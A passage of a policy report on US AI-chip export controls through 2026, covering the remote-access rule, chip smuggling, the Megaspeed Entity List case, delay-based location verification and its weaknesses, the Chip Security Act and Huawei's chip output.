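A data-centre company could get more than this by becoming a "validated end user", a customer whom the US government had vetted in advance. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes the aim as giving advanced chips and models to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required a track record or a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security at large data centres, compliance with US export law, and respect for human rights. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies covered by US controls. Validated end users report to the Bureau and can expect American officials to visit.

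The Framework also introduced the first export control on AI models themselves. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted open-weight models.

These conditions came closer than anything else in American export law to offering chips in return for meeting a standard. A cloud company in India or Brazil had a reason to improve its security, because approval would get it hardware it could not find elsewhere, and the United States could withdraw approval if the company stopped meeting the standard. But the standard was meant to keep chips and model weights away from thieves and foreign armies, and it did not include the other duties that safety rules usually impose, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

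The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, complained to the Bureau that the Framework amounted to a worldwide licensing regime with national quotas. It said the Framework would cover mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025). Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework and would replace it.

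The replacement took eighteen months, and in that time the US government made separate deals with individual governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The US therefore continued to trade chips for security after the Framework ended, but governments now negotiated the terms. Companies in countries without such a deal had no published conditions they could meet to qualify.

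### Which chips China may buy

The policy on direct sales to China changed several times in less than a year. Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip weak enough to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

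In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, more than three times the limit, and better memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips had to be on sale in the United States already, the buyer needed security procedures, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The rule does not require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

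Shipments of this generation of Nvidia chips had halted by the end of November 2026. Companies that had planned to run their models on H200s were having to reconsider their plans, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had just said that the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

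### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one. The Bureau said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Bureau did require a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and it issued guidance clarifying this in 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. But a Singaporean company could legally own the chips and let a Chinese company use them.

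The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 16 November, changed that. Press summaries conflict on several points, but the text resolves most of them.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The United States already restricted chip exports to China, and the new rule covers Chinese customers of data centres elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes it as a restriction on data centres inside the embargoed countries.

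A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a low threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 760 of them would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore applies even to customers who rent far too little computing power to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule does not add up what a customer rents from separate, unconnected providers, so a customer could stay below the rule's threshold at each provider while exceeding it in total.

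The Bureau applies the licence requirement to the chip and has not declared cloud computing to be an export. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips lawfully for local customers and later starts to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the present owner had no part in the original purchase, and that putting an American chip inside a foreign server does not exempt it. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export-control law, but the Bureau did not have to wait for that bill because it regulated the hardware.

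The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the government published it. Data centres that were already serving such customers have a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, "or face future export restrictions". *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives the end of this grace period as the date the rule takes effect.

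Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the Bureau did not publish country-by-country evidence for this. The Bureau also warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

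There are two important exemptions. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need the licence for the five countries, provided that the government gets monthly reports. The rule on Chinese customers also does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see in an online shop or on a social network. The Bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security, although the chips that run them could also run other software.

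The Bureau also gave foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. It formally repealed the Framework but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The United States ended 2026 with much tighter controls on who may use its chips, but the repeal had removed the control on model weights, its only export control written specifically for models.

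Governments in the region had no part in writing the rule, but they have had to react quickly because their companies must carry it out. Singapore said that it was studying the measure and talking to Washington about access for trusted companies. Garekar expects a two-tier market there, in which American cloud companies are exempt and local ones must apply for licences and check who ultimately owns their customers. Malaysia told the operators of 117 data-centre projects to comply, according to the Thai outlet PostToday (2026), with almost $100 billion of investment at stake. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies the projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed.

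### How many chips get through

Diversion means chips reach a user or country for which the United States has not licensed them. It certainly happens, but estimates of its scale vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025.

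A developer who gathered 30,000 chips in one place could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. If the central estimate is right, China obtained 140,000 chips through diversion in one year, which is less than 1% of the world's stock of AI chips in 2026. Diversion on that scale could supply a few serious projects, but it is far too small to give China as much computing power as the United States.

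The prosecutions give a lower limit on the scale of smuggling. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, in which one company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, but not the company itself, in a case involving about $2.5 billion of server sales. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. American officials cannot arrest anyone in Singapore, so they have good reason to answer such requests.

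The Bureau, which enforces these controls, has fewer than 600 staff to handle export licences for every kind of sensitive technology. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Nvidia took in $57 billion over three months in the autumn of 2025, which equals the Bureau's 2026 budget roughly every nine hours. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Bureau therefore depends on sellers to check their customers and on data centres to check theirs, and both lose money when they turn a customer away. Proposals to have chips report their location, such as the Chip Security Act, are partly a response to this shortage of inspectors.

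### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation by November 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys all applicable laws. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026).

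The case also exposed a split in the American government. On 13 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen". Rupar (2026), a journalist, posted the remark the same day. Asked about the dispute, Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Three days after Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department issued the new rule. In its accompanying statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department unusually credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

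Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the Bureau put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, with a presumption that the Bureau will deny any licence. The Bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. This low standard of proof lets the government act before a trial, but a company can also lose its suppliers without proof that it did anything wrong.

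Officials from several departments sit on the committee that decides on listings, and under the regulations a majority can add a company. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule. If Bessent's account is accurate, a department with a different view of China policy could delay the listing for months by not acting.

The listing may also matter less than the rule did. In the Reuters report, Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said that the rule would have a much bigger effect on China than adding one company to the Entity List. The same report says that while the Framework was neither enforced nor replaced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Most of that trade did not require smuggling because it was legal for the companies to rent the chips.

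### Do the controls work, and for whom?

Supporters of the controls mainly cite military advantage. In explaining the new rule, the Bureau listed uses of advanced AI that worried it, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips should not be for sale to its "foremost enemy". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such a ban, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

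Some evidence that the controls have an effect comes from a Chinese state newspaper, which has little reason to exaggerate the country's difficulties. In it, Tao quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters cost so much. Xiang also says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers.

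Nvidia's main objection is that bans create a protected market for Huawei. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) sets this view beside Amodei's. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but its argument matters for enforcement because the United States cannot threaten to withhold chips from Chinese developers once they have switched to Chinese ones. However, each chip sold in the meantime adds to what China can train. Preserving this leverage is also worthwhile only if the US government intends to use it, and it has never made sales depend on how a Chinese developer behaves.

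China's commerce ministry rejects the controls altogether. On 17 November it said that the new rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted the supply chain, and it threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The complaint about third countries is reasonable, because a Malaysian company that rents computers in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may now need permission from the US government even though it breaks no Malaysian law.

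### Rare earths and the limits of the lever

China has its own chokepoint, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, hard drives, missiles and some chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after a steep rise in American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them. Within weeks Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory because it lacked magnets. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again in July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision was part of the deal over magnets.

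The same sequence occurred on a larger scale that autumn. In late September the Bureau extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value, and that it would review applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, in effect creating its own version of the US foreign direct product rule.

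Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. China could force this exchange, as a small country could not, because the United States depends on it for a material that is hard to replace quickly. The same pressure could work against an attempt to enforce a safety standard through chips.

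The US government alone decides who is denied chips, and it can change its mind for reasons unrelated to anything a developer has done. Within a year it banned the H20 and allowed it again, dropped the Framework, suspended the ownership rule and opened the way for a much better chip than the H20. Access to chips also does not depend on safety testing. The November rule would still apply to a Chinese laboratory that adopted every test in the EU's Code of Practice. An American company that tested nothing could keep receiving chips in Singapore without a licence, as long as the monthly reports arrived.

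## Checking where chips are: location verification

An American exporter can lawfully ship a server to Malaysia and not know a year later whether it is still there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security often doesn't know either. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

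Location verification is meant to close that gap, and the leading proposal is to measure how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back.

### How a delay-based check works

The check needs a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. Each advanced AI chip already holds its own secret cryptographic key, which it uses to prove its identity. The landmark sends the chip a random number, signed so the chip can verify the sender. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Only a holder of the key can produce the chip's signature, and nobody can prepare it in advance because the number is unpredictable.

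Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres.

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, routers hold data in queues and the chip needs time to sign. Signing that takes 3 milliseconds, for example, adds 300 km to this upper limit. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

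In some places, this is enough to show that a chip is not in China. A chip that responds to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds over fibre must be within about 1,000 km, and the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, but that would raise the limit only to 1,500 km. The response doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within range. A 40-millisecond response shows very little, since the limit is then 4,000 km, which includes both Singapore and Shanghai.

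The chip must answer much faster when the check is done near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there in under 1.5 milliseconds, including its signing time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays from several landmarks to confine the chip to the area where the circles around them all overlap. It also suggests that users close to a restricted country may need extra methods.

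A fast answer to a delay check therefore proves that a chip is outside China, but a slow answer or none doesn't show where it is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended the method as a way for an owner to prove that a chip is not in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the scheme and compared it with satellite positioning. GPS is far more precise but easier to fake, because a receiver works out its position from signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate.

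### How someone could cheat

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to defeat a delay check. A smuggler could lengthen the delay by sending traffic along an indirect path. This hides the chip's location but also prevents the smuggler from showing that the chip is where it should be, so it helps only if the regulator accepts slow responses.

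Shortening the delay is more useful to a smuggler, who might lease unused fibre and fast connections to make a distant chip seem close. This could work if the landmark converts time to distance using delays typical of the public internet, since a private line can be faster. Using the speed of light in fibre as the limit rules this out for any cable, but it makes the circles larger, so the check will fail to clear more chips that are where they should be.

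The most damaging attacks get around the delay that distance adds to a chip's response. Attackers who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could put it on a computer in Singapore and have that computer answer for the chip. They could also take over a landmark and report false times.

### Comparing the methods

Delay checks have several rivals, which Avellar and Grunewald rate for effectiveness.

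| Method | What happens | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Auditors trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs | Low | Forged papers, hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit, count chips and read serial numbers | High | Expensive; operators can stage the scene |
| Video inspection | Fixed cameras or staff show the racks to an auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
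| Return request | The owner sends randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours | High | Replicas and swapped identifiers |
| Delay check | Landmarks time the chip's signed answers | High | Cannot see chips before installation |

A return request can work with a small sample. Suppose a company has diverted a tenth of its chips and the Bureau asks for 30 at random. The chance that the company still has all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The disruption would be modest, as data centres already replace failed chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year.

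Even on-site inspectors can be fooled. According to the 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case, the defendants set up dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers by having a powered-on chip prove its identity by signing a challenge, which a dummy cannot do even if its serial number is genuine.

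*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds delay checks and physical inspections the most feasible, and considers delay checks more robust than video, mailed-in chips, inventory software or other ways of locating a chip. It views mailed-in chips less favorably than Avellar and Grunewald, who give such return requests their top rating.

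CSET recommends a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Companies would first try methods they choose themselves, and the Bureau could later require the best ones. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed owners several times. CSET also wants a Bureau-certified third party to run the landmarks, because a chip company that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

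### What it would cost and what it would miss

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald use the earlier IAPS work to estimate that developing the firmware (the software built into the chip) would cost under $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about 5% of the Bureau's 2026 budget. These estimates exclude the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail to respond.

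Investigating unresponsive chips could take considerable work. Suppose the rules cover two million chips abroad and 1% of them are offline at any moment for repairs, network faults or other ordinary reasons. The system would then show 20,000 unresponsive chips, and investigators could not tell from this which had been smuggled. They could rule out most of them by waiting a few days, but they would still have to visit some sites, and the Bureau is already short of inspectors. The administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

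Delay checks also cannot track a chip while it is being shipped. If a smuggler diverts it between the factory and the data centre, the only sign at the landmark will be that the chip never came online. US authorities have used older techniques for this stage, hiding trackers in the packaging of selected shipments and sometimes inside Dell and Super Micro servers, according to a Reuters report summarised by Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*.

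CSET concludes that location verification would help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. This seems right for a case like the Indian one. Moscow is about 5,000 km from Mumbai, so a chip there could not respond to a landmark in Mumbai over fibre in less than about 50 milliseconds. The check would not have confirmed that the chips were where they were supposed to be, which would have given the Bureau a reason to visit a drug company that owned 8,000 of them, but it would not have recovered the chips.

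### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

The committee's text would let the Commerce Department choose the "chip security mechanism", so it does not require delay checks. The definition, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an operator who knows the date can move things around beforehand. The objection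 is sound, although the quoted wording does not prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The original bill allowed 180 days. Companies would also have to tell the Bureau if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

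The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had said otherwise to him in private. When technical safeguards came up, he said, its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that Nvidia's people never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview, published on 12 November.

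Foster has a stake in the matter, but other evidence supports what he says about the technology. Engineers have built a rudimentary delay check for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop".

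A prototype does not show whether the method would work on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. Trade associations want the technology validated at a global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. CSET's trial period would resolve this, provided the law sets an end date.

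In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so proposals that might stall on their own have a better chance of passing as part of it. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

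A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make Commerce keep a licence requirement for remote access, the subject of its November rule. The House could vote within days. Negotiators softened one of the three bills, the one on chipmaking equipment, so the March deadlines for tracking may have changed too.

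### Nvidia's own tracking tool

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, it said it would make the tool compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips ("neoclouds"). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that these companies will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau.

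The software combines network delays with telemetry, the data servers send about their own operation, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 1% or less of the world's stock, so the tool is well past the prototype stage but far from the global scale the trade associations want.

The requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. But it doesn't cover resellers or shell companies that buy servers, because they aren't neoclouds, and smugglers have used both. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in not finding that its customers broke the rules, a conflict that CSET's third party would avoid. The policy is voluntary, so Nvidia can drop it when political pressure eases.

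Shepardson and Freifeld say the chip measures gained momentum after revelations that Jensen Huang had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now on the Entity List. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he never gave her sensitive information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

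Huang conceded at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had earlier said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the Action Fund. He told the senators that Fleet Intelligence would help but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That last point is true, and it also shifts part of the responsibility to the government.

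### Security, trust and chips already sold

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 against building back doors or kill switches into chips, because hackers and hostile states would look for them. A location check is milder than a kill switch. It needs a small program that answers a challenge, and customers can inspect that program if Nvidia publishes the code, as it said in 2025 it planned to do. But the check adds a connection to machines that some owners keep offline for safety. The March text addresses this by allowing on-site audits instead.

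Critics also worry that location checks will lead to controls on whether chips can run. Foster has long wanted chips that won't start without a valid licence, and says he will introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A foreign government could reasonably refuse to run its hospitals or banks on hardware that Washington might switch off. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can answer that it doesn't require an off switch, but they can't promise that a later Congress won't require one.

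Critics also object that location verification could enable surveillance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. The Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so a location check adds little. Locating a chip to within 1,000 km reveals less than a delivery address. But a central register of every chip and its owner would reveal much more, especially if combined with telemetry, and CSET's system requires someone to hold such records.

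Some buyers may respond by choosing Chinese chips. Nvidia would then lose sales, and the United States would lose some of its leverage. But a buyer with nothing to hide gives up little by proving where its chips are, and it might even benefit. Singapore is asking Washington to give trusted companies easier access, and a company that could show every day that its chips were still in Singapore would have a better case than one that could only give its word.

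Chips already sold are the hardest to deal with. A firmware update could add delay checks to some of them, but smugglers will not install it. The March text would cover an older chip only when someone re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Millions of chips would therefore stay outside the system until they wear out or become too outdated to matter.

### The right place and the wrong customer

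In his opening statement, Scott complained about smuggling and about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location verification would do nothing about remote use, because those chips are where their owners say they are and would pass every check.

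Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify. A location check doesn't reveal the user or the purpose, since a landmark in Singapore receives the same signature after the same few milliseconds whether the chip is recommending films for a local streaming service or training an untested model for a laboratory in Beijing. To identify the user, a seller or cloud company has to investigate its customers, some of whom hide behind shell companies. To verify the purpose, Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, which they rate low for effectiveness, and auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, which they rate medium. Neither method examines the model itself. Hardware that reports what a chip computes would be a different and much less mature technology.

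## China's chips and falling compute needs: how long the hardware lever lasts

Tracking a chip or refusing to sell it affects only developers who need that chip. They may need it less if Chinese factories make a substitute or if better training methods produce the same model with fewer chips. Chinese factories are still far behind, but training methods are improving so fast that in two years a medium-sized company may be able to train a model that requires a large data centre today.

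### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs most of China's own AI chips and increasingly relies on SMIC to manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth as many as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's projected 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

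Much of that output depends on foreign parts that Huawei can no longer legally buy. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower, cheaper kind, which suits only part of the work of running a model.

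Memory is therefore the tightest limit for now. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly, and on optimistic assumptions Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028.

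Lithography is the slower problem to solve. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030 and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

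Huawei's long-term answer is to stack layers of circuitry, which packs in more transistors without printing them smaller. It is trying this on phone chips first and plans to use it in AI chips from 2030. The machines that bond the layers are mostly free of export controls. Besi, the leading maker of one type, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

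These forecasts could be too pessimistic about Huawei, which already seems to be ahead of its earlier plans. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's newer chips contain two, so the target meant perhaps 800,000 finished chips, about half of what Epoch AI now expects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes an even more pessimistic claim, that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's.

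### Enough chips for one large model

China is unlikely to match Nvidia this decade, but it could train a dangerous model without doing so. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 30,000 H100s for 96 days. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 is 29 times that many. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese memory are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, enough for four such runs at once. If the Chinese government wanted one developer to have the chips, American export controls could not prevent a run of this size.

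Huawei's Ascend chips are hard to train models on. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI, though Chinese developers who have no alternative may help improve it.

Chinese chips are closer to competitive for inference, which means running a model after training. Much of that work depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Tao reports that developers can already run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. The United States may therefore lose its influence over how Chinese companies deploy models well before it loses its influence over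 how they train them.

With shipments halted, Washington has few sales left to threaten to cut off, but it could offer to resume them in return for concessions. That offer still has value for now. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Chinese factories could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, because three million H200s have more than three times the processing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. The offer will lose value as Huawei's output grows.

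### How far Chinese models trail

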